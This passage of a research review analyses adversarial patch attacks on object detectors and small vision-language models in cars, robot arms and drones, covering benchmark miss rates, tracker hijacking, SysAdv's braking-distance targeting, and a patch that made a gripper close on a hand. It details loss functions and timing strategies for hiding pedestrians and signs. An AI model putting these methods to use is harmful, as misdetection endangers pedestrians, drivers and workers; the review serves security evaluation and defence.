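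Conditioning also has drawbacks, because it leaves out the people who are easiest to hide and tests each model on a different set of images. The car misses a pedestrian hidden by a grey square just as it misses one hidden by an optimised pattern, so the usual rate is the better measure of how many people the car misses. The conditional rate is still better for measuring how much the pattern contributes.

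Grey is also not a neutral colour for a detector, as tests by Bayer and colleagues showed. In the figures of Liang and colleagues, InternVL3-2B, a model that takes text as well as images, correctly located about 276 of 999 pedestrians (27.6 per cent) without a patch and 305 with the grey patch. The patch even seems to have helped it find people. The conditional rate would probably have been different with another control colour.

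### Eleven models under one measure

Liang and colleagues measured the conditional rate for three detectors with fixed classes, three open-vocabulary detectors and five vision-language models. A vision-language model takes an image and a written request, and in this study it returns box coordinates without a confidence score. All five models have at most 4 billion parameters, so they are candidates for a robot's onboard computer.

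For each model, the researchers optimised a separate patch with full access to the model, using 1,324 photographs, each showing one person. The square patch was centred on the person, and its sides were half as long as the shorter side of the person's box. Depending on the model, the loss lowered the confidence score, the similarity between image and text, or the probability of the token that opens a box in the output. The threshold was 0.5 for detectors with fixed classes and 0.3 for open-vocabulary ones.

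The table shows the results on 331 other photographs and on 999 street scenes from Waymo's driving dataset, which were not used in the optimisation. All figures are percentages of the people the model detected when the grey patch was applied.

| Model | Missed | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere | Waymo: missed | Waymo: no box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fixed classes* | | | | | | |
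| YOLO11s | 78.3 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 86.1 | 81.5 |
| YOLO26s | 65.3 | 62.2 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 38.7 | 31.0 |
| RT-DETRv2 | 61.9 | 53.5 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 80.4 | 61.2 |
| *Open vocabulary* | | | | | | |
| YOLO-World | 18.2 | 15.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 25.3 | 22.4 |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | 63.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 10.8 | 62.1 | 8.8 |
| Grounding DINO Base | 54.9 | 29.9 | 10.7 | 14.3 | 40.2 | 1.4 |
| *Vision-language* | | | | | | |
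| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 9.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3-2B | 57.7 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 35.4 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 18.7 | 39.7 | 0.0 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 55.2 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 14.3 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 0.0 |

The rates for the detectors (18 to 78 per cent) and the vision-language models (9 to 58 per cent) overlap widely, so replacing one type with the other would not in itself protect a robot. YOLO26s, one of the newest detectors here, is also clearly vulnerable to a white-box patch. Small differences in the table mean little because, with at most 331 photographs per model, a rate of 60 per cent has a margin of error of at least 5 points.

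The confidence threshold changes the detectors' results much more than that. Liang and colleagues tested each detector at four thresholds:

| Missed, in per cent, at a threshold of | YOLO11s | YOLO26s | RT-DETRv2 | YOLO-World | Grounding DINO Tiny | Grounding DINO Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67.2 | 40.7 | 34.7 | 11.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | – | – | – | 16.8 | 29.3 | 22.5 |
| 0.25 | 73.1 | 56.7 | 49.8 | – | – | – |
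| 0.3 | – | – | – | 18.2 | 63.6 | 54.9 |
| 0.4 | – | – | – | 23.1 | 81.2 | 77.4 |
| 0.5 | 78.3 | 65.3 | 61.9 | – | – | – |
| 0.7 | 83.8 | 67.9 | 68.6 | – | – | – |

At a confidence threshold of 0.1, the patch barely affects Grounding DINO Tiny, while at 0.4 it hides four out of five people. Most of the patched people must have kept a well-placed box with a score between 0.1 and 0.4. YOLO11s loses two thirds of the people even at 0.1, so its patch pushes most scores much lower. A single success rate at the customary threshold does not show this difference. Low thresholds also look better here than they would on a robot, because the conditional rate leaves out the additional false alarms they cause.

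Vision-language models have no threshold to adjust, but their results depend on the wording of the request. MiniCPM-V 4.6 was the most robust model in the main test, missing 9.2 per cent, but it missed between 20 and 43 per cent when Liang and colleagues reworded the request and kept the same patch. For LFM2.5-VL-3B, rewording lowered the miss rate from 14.3 to about 2 per cent.

### Missing boxes and wrong boxes

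Liang and colleagues attribute the type of failure mainly to how a model produces its output. A detector with fixed classes drops any box whose score is too low, so a successful patch usually leaves no box. InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B begin their answer with a token that signals a box, and suppressing this token has the same effect. The other three vision-language models write coordinates as ordinary text whether or not they detect the person, so an attacker can shift the box but can hardly delete it.

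A wrong box is harder for a robot to notice than a missing one. If a tracker has followed a pedestrian for two seconds and the box vanishes, the software can keep the pedestrian in its list for a while or slow the robot down. If a box arrives in the expected format but in the wrong place, the software has no sign of an error, and a vision-language model doesn't supply a confidence score that might have been suspiciously low. A missing box can also go unnoticed, because on a real road an empty answer often means that nobody is there. In the tests an empty answer was always wrong, because every image contained exactly one person.

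A box on the patch may be the worst case, because the robot continues to follow something that moves with the person. On a pedestrian whose box is 100 by 200 pixels, the patch measures 50 by 50, so software that infers distance from the height of the box around the patch would place the person four times too far away. Liang and colleagues consider this failure arguably more severe than a box elsewhere. Under P3A's strict rate, it would not count as a successful attack, because the box touches the person.

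The category "box elsewhere" includes every box whose IoU is below 0.5 with both the person and the patch, even a box around the pedestrian's head. Some of these failures are therefore the partial detections that Cao and colleagues consider harmless. The required overlap matters most for models that always return a box. When Liang and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 0.9, the rate for Qwen3-VL-2B, which never failed to return a box, rose from 20.1 to 95.6 per cent, while the rate for InternVL3-2B rose only from 57.7 to 62.8 per cent.

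On the Waymo images, several models' failures changed from missing boxes to wrong ones. The share of people for whom InternVL3-2B returned a wrong box rose from 1 to 31 per cent, even though its overall rate appeared to improve, falling from 57.7 to 35.4 per cent. For Grounding DINO Tiny, the share with a wrong box rose from 14 to 53 per cent. The three detectors with fixed classes still failed mostly by returning no box. InternVL3-2B's figures are less certain than the others because they are based on the 305 pedestrians it found under the grey patch.

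### Digital patches and real viewpoints

In the benchmark, a 2026 preprint, Liang and colleagues pasted the patches into the images without printing or photographing them, and assumed an attacker with full access to each model. The rates therefore describe a favourable case for the attacker.

A test by Yuan and Zhang shows how a pasted patch can mislead. They attached printed patches to seven objects, including road signs and a book, photographed them from many positions, and then pasted the same patches into matching views. An attack succeeded if it made an image classifier produce the intended wrong label. Averaged over all views, the printed patches succeeded in 45 per cent of cases and the pasted ones in 52 per cent, which looks like good agreement.

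The agreement disappears when the results are separated by view. From less than a metre away and more than 45 degrees to the side, the printed patches succeeded in 0.2 per cent of cases and the pasted ones in 60 per cent. From 3 metres or more and nearly straight ahead, the printed patches succeeded in 25 per cent and the pasted ones in 14 per cent. These errors partly cancelled out in the average. A success rate for a vehicle or robot therefore needs to be broken down by distance and angle, because a car approaching a pedestrian passes through these views in a fixed order and has less room to brake in each than in the one before.

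## From a wrong score to a wrong manoeuvre in road vehicles

A low score in one frame rarely changes what a car does. A car runs a stop sign only if the sign is missing from the tracker's list when the car reaches its minimum braking distance, the shortest distance from the line at which full braking can still stop it in time. At a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, this distance is about 10 metres at 25 mph (40 km/h), 15 metres at 30 mph and 20 metres at 35 mph.

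### How long a tracker keeps a lost object

Detectors make mistakes even without an attack, so a tracker doesn't respond to each one immediately. It adds an object only after H detections in a row, which filters out brief false alarms, and deletes one only after R frames in a row without a matching detection. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, cite recommended settings of 0.2 seconds for H and 2 seconds for R, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second. At that setting, a hiding attack must succeed in 60 consecutive frames to make the tracker delete an object. They conclude that this requires a success rate of over 98 per cent per frame, which no published attack had reached.

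Even a per-frame success rate of 98 per cent (59/60) would often be too low. If frames were independent, an attack with that rate would succeed in all 60 frames of a given run only 36 per cent of the time.

Other trackers delete objects much sooner. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists an R of 6 frames for Baidu's Apollo and 5 for Autoware.AI, an open-source driving system. If an attack had a 90 per cent chance of success in each frame, independently of the others, it would succeed in six consecutive frames 53 per cent of the time, but in 60 only 0.2 per cent of the time.

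An attack that begins before the tracker has accepted the object only has to prevent H detections in a row, and does not have to outlast R. Suppose H is 4 and an attack hides a sign in 70 per cent of frames. Over 60 independent frames, the chance of at least one run of four detections is about 28 per cent, so the tracker would not accept the sign in about 72 per cent of approaches. The 98 per cent requirement therefore applies to objects that the tracker already holds, and a patch that works at long range can avoid it.

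In *RACF*, Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026) measured how the gap's length affected a small research car driving towards a stop sign indoors. The car measures its distance to the sign with a depth camera, using only the pixels that the detector assigns to the sign, so a missed detection also removes the distance reading needed for braking. Each attack began after the detector had found the sign reliably and continued while the car had to brake.

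| Duration of the patch attack | Frames without a detection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 7–8 | 50% |
| 1 second | 15–16 | 90% |
| 3 seconds | 48–58 | 100% |

Braking too late also counted as a success for the attacker. A full-size car has different braking distances and may have a longer memory, so these times do not apply to it directly. But the test shows that half a second without detections can be enough for the attack to succeed if it comes at the wrong moment.

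### Turning the tracker against the car

Jia and colleagues exploit the tracker itself in an attack they call tracker hijacking. Most trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts each object's next position from its estimated position and velocity and corrects both with the new detection. In a single frame, the attacker removes the box around a car and creates a similar box slightly to one side. The tracker matches the false box to the car and assigns the car a sideways velocity. When the attack stops, the tracker predicts the wrong position for the car, and the real box may no longer match that prediction.

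Suppose the car's box is 100 pixels wide and stationary in the image, and the tracker accepts a match if the IoU is at least 0.3. The attacker shifts the box by 40 pixels, which gives an IoU of 0.43. If the filter moves its estimate all the way to the false box, it estimates a velocity of 40 pixels per frame and predicts the next box 80 pixels from the real car. The predicted box then has an IoU of only 0.11 with the real one, so the match fails after a single attacked frame. If the filter moves its estimate only halfway to the false box, its next prediction is 40 pixels off. The real box still matches, and the attacker has to attack more frames.

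To find the best shift δ, Jia and colleagues solve

max_δ M(b + δ, T), subject to M(b + δ, T) ≤ λ.

Here b is the true box, T is the object's current track, M is the cost of matching the two, and λ is the highest cost at which the tracker accepts a match. The false box must also overlap the patch.

They tested the attack digitally with YOLOv3 on 20 suitable video clips picked from 100 random ones. The attack needed two to three consecutive frames on average. One frame was enough in 50 or 30 per cent of cases, depending on how much weight the filter gave to new detections. With three frames the success rate was nearly 100 per cent, compared with at most 25 per cent for an attack that only hides the car.

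If an attacker hijacks the track of a parked car and shifts it towards the road, the tracker reports a vehicle cutting in, and with R at 60 frames this false vehicle can last for 2 seconds. If the attacker shifts the track of the car ahead out of the lane, the real car is missing until the detector has found it H times, which takes 0.2 seconds at the recommended setting. A vehicle at 50 km/h covers 2.8 metres in that time, so a single hijack would probably cause a collision only if the gap was already small, and needless braking for a false vehicle seems the more realistic danger.

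Jia and colleagues did not print the patches or simulate the car's response. Their method also uses the tracker's current state to compute a new patch for each attacked frame. A printed patch cannot change between frames, and an attacker would rarely know that state exactly.

Some driving systems use one network to turn images directly into driving commands, and may have no separate tracker to compensate for brief errors. *AD²* (2026) found that perturbing only some of the frames in simulated drives made such systems drive significantly worse.

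### Five stop-sign attacks and no missed stop

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether published attacks on stop signs would make a car break the law. They printed full-size signs using attacks by Eykholt and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, as well as FTE, from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). They paired these attacks with four detectors, in five combinations. They placed the signs at the roadside and filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away along a car's path, whereas earlier tests had often moved the camera straight towards the sign.

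They used the videos to calculate how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. They then simulated a car with a tracker, Apollo's planner and OpenPilot's speed control. If, for example, a detector had missed the sign in 60 per cent of the video frames in one distance range, the simulation randomly dropped 60 per cent of the detections in that range. They ran each combination ten times at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

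| Attack | Detector | Frames without a detection, in per cent | Stop-line violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | YOLOv2 | 71.2 | 0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | YOLOv3 | 53.1 | 0 |
| FTE | YOLOv3 | 53.3 | 0 |
| FTE | YOLOv5 | 41.0 | 0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 5.2 | 0 |

The car stopped every time because the tracker was already tracking the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance, which is about 15 metres at 30 mph. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLOv3 detected the sign altered by Zhao and colleagues' method in 90.4 per cent of frames. Under the simulation's random draws, the chance of six misses in a row at that range is less than one in a million.

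The per-frame rates also overstate the attacks' effect. Each rate is the average share of missed frames over the nine distance ranges, and YOLOv2 missed even the clean sign in every frame beyond 20 metres. By the same calculation, the clean sign would have a "success rate" of 66 per cent, so the stickers added only about 5 points to give 71.2 per cent. For FTE on YOLOv5, the rate was 41 per cent for the altered sign and would have been 26 per cent for the clean one.

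The random draws may have favoured the car. On a real approach, consecutive frames show almost the same view, so misses tend to cluster and cause longer gaps in detection than independent draws with the same average. The zero also applies only where the car stopped reliably at a clean sign. In a later comparison, Wang, Luo and colleagues left out YOLOv2 above 25 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph because the car did not stop reliably at a clean sign in those cases.

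### Aiming the attack at the braking distance

Wang, Luo and colleagues then developed SysAdv, which changes how an existing attack chooses the sizes of the sign during optimisation. Earlier attacks sampled all sizes within a range equally often, but a driving car does not record them equally often. The sign is again s = f · L/D pixels wide, with focal length f, real width L and distance D. If the car starts at distance D₀ and drives at speed v while the camera records η frames per second, the number of frames recorded before the sign reaches size s is

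F(s) = (η/v) · (D₀ − f · L/s).

The derivative, η · f · L/(v · s²), gives the density of frames at each size. It falls with the square of the size, so the camera records about four times as many frames with the sign close to 30 pixels wide as with the sign close to 60. SysAdv therefore samples each size s_i with the probability

p(s_i) = (1/s_i²) / Σ_k (1/s_k²).

SysAdv also restricts the sign sizes to those that can affect whether the car stops. The smallest is the sign's size at the distance where the detector first finds a clean sign, and the largest is its size at the minimum braking distance. Narrowing the range strengthens the patch. In a simulation of Eykholt and colleagues' attack, a patch optimised for widths of 30 to 100 pixels hid the sign in 70.5 per cent of frames, averaged over the distance ranges, while one optimised for 30 to 416 pixels did so in 51.9 per cent.

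Wang, Luo and colleagues tested each change separately and both together:

| Stop-line violations, in per cent | Original attack | Size distribution only | Restricted range only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, YOLOv2, 25 mph | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| FTE, YOLOv3, 25 mph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| FTE, YOLOv3, 30 mph | 0 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| FTE, YOLOv5, 25 mph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| FTE, YOLOv5, 30 mph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
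| FTE, YOLOv5, 35 mph | 0 | 30 | 40 | 100 |

The average violation rate rose from zero to about 70 per cent, although the average share of hidden frames rose much less. For FTE on YOLOv5, that share rose from 41.0 to 62.3 per cent over all distances, but from 26.6 to 57.4 per cent in the range that matters. Achieving the violation rate of 10 per cent at 25 mph required an extra smoothness penalty during optimisation.

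The attacks on YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 worked better at higher speeds. A faster car has to detect the sign from further away, where the sign is small and the patch is most effective. A car at 25 mph doesn't have to detect the sign until about 10 metres from the line. Between 10 and 15 metres, the combined FTE attack without the smoothness penalty hid the sign from YOLOv5 in only 4.3 per cent of frames.

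Braking strength has a similar effect. At 35 mph, a car needs 36 metres to stop if it brakes at 3.4 metres per second squared instead of 6. The original FTE attack caused no violations with the stronger braking, but with the gentler braking it caused them in 20 per cent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50 per cent with Autoware's. The finding that published attacks never make the car run the sign therefore depends on how hard the car can brake. SysAdv caused violations in an average of 98 per cent of runs across all the tracker and braking settings tested.

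Violations also differ in severity. *AdROD* (2026), which uses a SysAdv patch in another simulator, distinguishes marginal stops, where the car stops on or slightly beyond the line, from missed stops, where it never confirms the sign and does not brake for it. Wang, Luo and colleagues count any run that ends beyond the line as a violation. SysAdv is also a white-box attack.

### Thirty tests on four commercial cars

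Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested the same three hiding attacks on the sign readers of four cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which appeared at a security conference in 2025. The researchers did not name the cars, which were 2023 or 2024 models. They optimised patterns for stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, printed them and drove each car past them three times on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when a driver would need it.

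Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs. Testing these five pairings of car and sign with three attacks and two substitute models gave 30 combinations. The attack never worked in 28 of them and worked every time in the other two, both against the same car's stop sign recognition. One used Eykholt and colleagues' attack with a pattern optimised on Faster R-CNN, and the other used Zhao and colleagues' attack with a pattern optimised on YOLOv5. Neither attack affected that car's recognition of speed limit signs.

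The overall success rate was thus 6.7 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the transfer tests of the original papers. The low average could mislead the owner of the one vulnerable car, whose stop sign reader failed in all six successful attack runs. Wang, Xie and colleagues reported their results to the manufacturers.

Three runs per combination provide little evidence about any single combination. An attack that fails three times out of three could still have a true success rate of up to 63 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Three identical outcomes are therefore too few to support the researchers' inference that more runs would be unlikely to change the results. The consistent failure across 28 combinations is stronger evidence.

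The low test speed also made the attacks harder. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign at 5 mph, but about 3 seconds at 35 mph, so the sign reader had far more chances to recognise the sign than it would have in normal traffic. An attack that failed on the car park roof might therefore work on a road, although the two that succeeded had to keep fooling the sign reader for the whole slow approach.

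Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the cars with sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. This figure counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only four models, each from a different brand. A brand may use different cameras and software across its models, so the real share is probably much smaller.

### Signs that a car remembers

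Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had driven past its position, which Wang, Xie and colleagues call spatial memorisation. They showed a sign to a stationary car for 1 or 3 seconds, hid it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. The three cars kept the sign in memory in every run, whereas a tracker typically keeps an object for only 2 or 3 seconds.

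If a car has such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign must succeed at every moment when the car could detect and store it, but one who wants to create a false sign needs to succeed at only one. If the sign is visible over a distance d, the car drives at speed v, and storing a detection takes a time t, there are m = d/(v · t) detection moments. With 30 metres, 30 mph and 0.22 seconds, m is about 10.

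If the moments are independent and the attack succeeds with probability q at each one, the probabilities for the whole approach are

P(hide) = q^m and P(appear) = 1 − (1 − q)^m.

Over ten moments, a hiding attack with a 90 per cent chance of success at each moment works on 0.9¹⁰ = 35 per cent of approaches. An appearing attack with a 10 per cent chance at each moment works on 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65 per cent. For the same success rate q at each moment, a hiding attack is never more likely to work than an appearing attack, because an attack that succeeds at every moment has also succeeded at least once.

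In practice the success rate changes with distance. Wang, Xie and colleagues therefore divide the approach into n ranges and multiply their rates, each raised to the power of the number of detection moments in that range:

SysHA = Π_i f_i^(m/n) and SysAA = 1 − Π_i (1 − f_i)^(m/n),

where f_i is the share of frames in range i in which the attack succeeds. One range in which the detector always finds the sign makes SysHA zero, however well the attack does elsewhere. If an attack works in every frame of one half of the approach and never in the other half, its average is 50 per cent, but it hides the sign in no approach and creates a false one in all of them.

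They used these formulas to recalculate the results of published attacks. For white-box hiding attacks, Eykholt and colleagues' rate fell from 56.8 to 6.6 per cent, FTE's from 47.5 to 5.2 per cent, and Zhao and colleagues' from 87.1 to 45.1 per cent. The recalculated rate for Zhao and colleagues' appearing attack was 87.6 per cent, although its per-frame rate was only about a third of their hiding attack's. In transfer attacks on six other models, the rates were 64.2 per cent for the appearing attack and 12.4 per cent for the hiding attack.

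The nested poster design of Zhao and colleagues was also almost unnecessary. It raised the success rate of an appearing attack from under 70 to over 80 per cent per frame, but only from 98.2 to 100 per cent over a whole approach to the poster.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. All the moments of one approach involve the same sign, lighting, camera and network, so an attack that fools the detector at one moment is likely to fool it at the next. If an attack always succeeded or failed at all ten moments together, the hiding attack in the example would work on 90 per cent of approaches and the appearing attack on 10 per cent. With partial dependence, the true rate lies between the 35 per cent calculated above and 90 per cent for the hiding attack, and between 10 per cent and the 65 per cent calculated above for the appearing attack.

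The commercial tests suggest that an attack's successes at different moments are not independent. Each combination either failed in all three runs or succeeded in all three. If successes were independent, an attack would need to succeed 97.7 per cent of the time at each moment to have an even chance of succeeding at all ten moments in all three runs. It seems more likely that the two successful patterns matched a lasting weakness in that car's detector.

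Memory also does not explain why results differed between the cars. The attacks fooled one of the three cars that remember signs, but the car without such a memory resisted every attack on its stop sign reader. Poor transfer between models could explain most of the failures on its own. Wang, Xie and colleagues present memory as a possible major factor, but their data do not separate its effect from that of poor transfer.

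### A production sign reader and small research cars

An earlier test on a real car had a much higher success rate. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) altered speed limit signs so that a classifier would read a different limit. They drove a car with a production sign-recognition system past the printed signs on a test track in Israel, at 30 to 70 km/h and at different times of day. They recorded the system's output from the car's internal network. About 40 per cent of the altered signs fooled the system, and those did so on almost every lap.

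The 40 per cent figure applies to signs that had already passed a strict selection. Morgulis and colleagues had shown about 1,500 altered signs on a television screen, photographed them from various angles, and run the photographs through a classifier that they had not used to make the signs. Only about 100 signs fooled it in more than 90 per cent of the views in which it read the unaltered sign correctly. The researchers then chose by hand which ones to print. The figure is therefore a fair estimate for a patient attacker, who could make the same selection without access to the car, but not for an arbitrary altered sign.

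Morgulis and colleagues also used a different criterion from the 2025 tests. They counted an attack as a failure if the reader did not react to the sign at all, which Wang, Xie and colleagues would have counted as a successful hiding attack. Morgulis and colleagues did count as successes the cases in which the reader froze for about a minute, which they had not expected and could not explain. At 50 km/h, a car covers over 800 metres in that time and could miss several genuine signs. Their recordings show what the reader reported, but not whether the car changed its speed.

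Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, measured an attack's effect on steering in small research vehicles. Each vehicle had a network that uses images of the road to predict a point to steer towards. This network is not an object detector and gives no confidence score. Each run had 5 seconds of normal driving and 8 seconds of attack, with ten runs per attack.

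| Attack | Mean steering deviation | Drop in frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lane lines projected onto the road | 0.27 | about 4% |
| Gradient attack on the camera image | 0.42 | 68.5% |
| Direct change to the network's output | 0.72 | under 1% |

The deviations are in the vehicle's own steering units. Only the projected lines came from outside the vehicle, and the other two attacks assumed that the attacker already controlled its software. With that access, overwriting the steering command was easier and more effective than fooling the network. The gradient attack ran on the vehicle's own computer and used so much processing time that it slowed the control loop, which may have caused part of the deviation.

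Gupta and Passerone describe a patch on the road that resembles dirt and causes a lane-centring system to steer left. Like the projected lines, it changes where the software places the lane, without needing to change an object's score.

### Missed pedestrians, ignored signs and needless braking

A missed pedestrian can lead directly to a collision. Wang, Luo and colleagues simulated this with an existing adversarial T-shirt and a version improved with SysAdv, pasting the patterns into real videos to measure how often detectors missed the wearer. Each rate comes from ten simulated runs:

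| Collisions with the pedestrian, in per cent | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, original shirt | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| YOLOv2, with SysAdv | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| YOLOv3, original shirt | 0 | 50 | 80 |
| YOLOv3, with SysAdv | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| YOLOv5, original shirt | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| YOLOv5, with SysAdv | 70 | 80 | 90 |

The original shirt caused collisions in 47 per cent of runs on average, so the reassuring result for stop signs does not extend to pedestrians. At the distances that matter, between 20 and 25 metres, YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 75.7 per cent of frames, compared with 57.1 per cent for the original FTE stop sign. Printed shirts would probably be less effective than pasted ones, and a car with LiDAR or radar might also detect the person without the camera.

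An ignored stop sign causes a crash only if another road user is in the way, and the driver of a car with driver assistance can still brake. A false speed limit can last longer than a missed stop, because a car that stores the wrong limit may keep applying it until the next sign.

Needless braking mainly endangers the vehicles behind. If a false obstacle stays in the tracker for 2 seconds and the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared for that time, it slows by 43 km/h, and a following driver who does not react gets 12 metres closer.

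*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) simulated the full sequence from a false vehicle position to braking. The attacker falsified position data that cars share with each other, so no detector score changed, but the planner received the same kind of error that a hijacked tracker would produce. When the attack made a vehicle in the next lane appear to be in the car's path, the car braked needlessly on 9 of 12 otherwise clear roads. It slowed by 11.7 km/h on average, or 52 per cent, within a second.

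When the attack made a stopped vehicle appear to be outside the car's path, the car braked late in 4 of 10 cases. The time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to under 1.5. In the worst case, the car was still driving at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left. Such a position error can cause dangerous driving even when the obstacle stays on the list of detected objects.

### Recorded crashes

In their discussion of weak perception, Gupta and Passerone cite a fatal crash in Florida involving a Tesla on Autopilot and a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber vehicle hit a pedestrian. They do not describe either crash as an attack. The crashes show that failures of automated driving can have severe consequences even without an attacker.

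Researchers carried out all the attacks described above as experiments in simulators, in laboratories, in a car park or on a test track. The success rates do not measure how often anyone tries such an attack on a public road. A real attack could be hard to recognise afterwards, because a person can remove a sticker or switch off a projector within minutes, and a record of the detector's output would show only a missed or false object. Investigators would need the camera images to tell a deliberate pattern from an ordinary error.

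## Robot arms, drones and robots that act without a score

An attack on a car usually has to work from many metres away, and the resulting error has to get past a tracker, a planner and often a second sensor. Robot arms and small drones tend to have fewer safeguards. Many have a single camera and a single detector, and their software may turn a detected position directly into a movement. They also work close to people, and a gripper moving at 25 centimetres per second reaches a hand 30 centimetres away in 1.2 seconds.

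Short distances help an attacker who uses small patterns. With the camera from the earlier example, which has a focal length of 711 pixels, a 5-centimetre sticker half a metre away is 71 pixels wide, as wide as a half-metre poster appears at 5 metres. But a camera on a drone or a robot's wrist moves all the time, so the pattern's apparent size and angle keep changing, and the pattern may drop out of view.

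An unnecessary stop also does less harm with a robot arm than with a car, because the arm has no traffic behind it and usually loses only time. An arm can therefore use a high confidence threshold, which makes it harder for an attacker to trigger a false grasp but easier to halt the work.

### A gripper that closed on a hand

In *Physical Adversarial Attack on a Robotic Arm* (2022), Jia, Poskitt and colleagues attacked an industrial arm set up to take cards from people's hands. A YOLOv3 model trained only to detect cards locates the card in images from a camera on the gripper. The software ignores detections with low scores and sends the centre of the remaining box to the controller. The arm follows this point as the card moves. When the point has stayed in place for 2 seconds, the gripper closes there and the detector stops running.

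The 2-second rule filters out brief errors, much as a car's tracker does, but it only checks whether the position is stable. A wrong position passes if it stays the same for long enough, and later frames can't correct it because the detector has stopped running by then.

The researchers stuck a printed patch on the card. One version only had to disturb the detected position. The other, the targeted version, had to move it to the hand, which combines a hiding attack on the card with an appearing attack on the hand. Leaving out some weights, its loss is

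L = Σ_card (o + c) + 1 / Σ_hand (o + c),

where o is the objectness and c is the class score for "card". The first sum covers the parts of the image where both scores are above their thresholds. The second covers the parts where the detector finds an object that does not look like a card. Minimising L lowers the scores on the card and raises them on the hand. In digital tests, using both scores in both places hid the card most thoroughly but did not always move the detection to the hand. Lowering only the card's objectness and raising only the hand's class score hit the intended place more often.

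Jia and colleagues optimised the patches on 50 photographs and tested them on 30 others. The targeted patch moved the detected card to the hand in 23 per cent of the test photographs. The untargeted patch had a reported success rate of 100 per cent, but any shift of the centre counted as a success, and the smallest shift was half a pixel in an image of 2,000 by 1,500 pixels.

On the real arm, the targeted patch made the gripper close on the person's hand in 5 of 20 trials, and the gripper missed the card in all 20. The untargeted patch succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. The paper defines success as hitting a hand, but those 18 are probably trials in which the gripper failed to take the card. The combined success rate of 57.5 per cent therefore seems to mix a dangerous outcome with a mostly harmless one.

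Five successes in 20 trials give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 9 to 49 per cent for the true rate. The researchers report no trials with a plain patch, so some failures may have occurred because the patch covered part of the card. In some trials the detector drew the correct box but the gripper still did not take the card. The researchers suspect that the detected position jumped about too much to satisfy the 2-second rule, in which case the rule prevented a false grasp.

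The attacker in this experiment knew the detector's weights and the rule for closing the gripper, and could photograph cards against a similar background. A person could easily notice the patch. The trials could use real hands because the arm has built-in limits on force and speed, so the result shows unwanted contact, not serious injury.

### Drones that search for objects or follow a person

A drone sees objects from above, at changing heights and angles, and many of the objects cover only a few pixels. In a 2023 conference paper, *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas optimised patches for such views. They used VisDrone, a set of drone photographs, and left out objects that covered less than 0.05 per cent of the image. At the detector's input size of 640 by 640 pixels, the smallest remaining objects measured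 about 14 by 14 pixels. A patch covering 30 per cent of the bounding box of such an object is about 8 pixels wide.

The loss lowers the product of objectness and class score, with penalties for abrupt colour changes and vivid colours. The table gives the average precision of a small YOLOv5 model when every object carried a digital patch covering 30 per cent of its box:

| Average precision, in per cent | No patch | Random noise | Optimised patch |
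|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 87 | 70 | 27 |
| People | 68 | 53 | 3 |
| Buses | 64 | 25 | 9 |
| Trucks | 46 | 14 | 3 |

For trucks, random noise alone caused 32 of the 43 points lost, so most of the loss came from covering the vehicle. For people, noise caused only 15 of the 65 points lost, and most of the loss came from the pattern itself.

A patch optimised for cars hid 78 per cent of the cars that the detector had found without it. A smaller patch, covering 20 per cent of the bounding box, hid 41 per cent. The larger patch also hid 76 per cent of cars from a second small YOLOv5 trained from different starting weights, and 69 to 79 per cent from two large YOLOv5 models. These models share a design and a set of training photographs, so the rates are weak evidence that the patch would work against an unknown drone's detector. Shrestha and colleagues left printed patches to future work.

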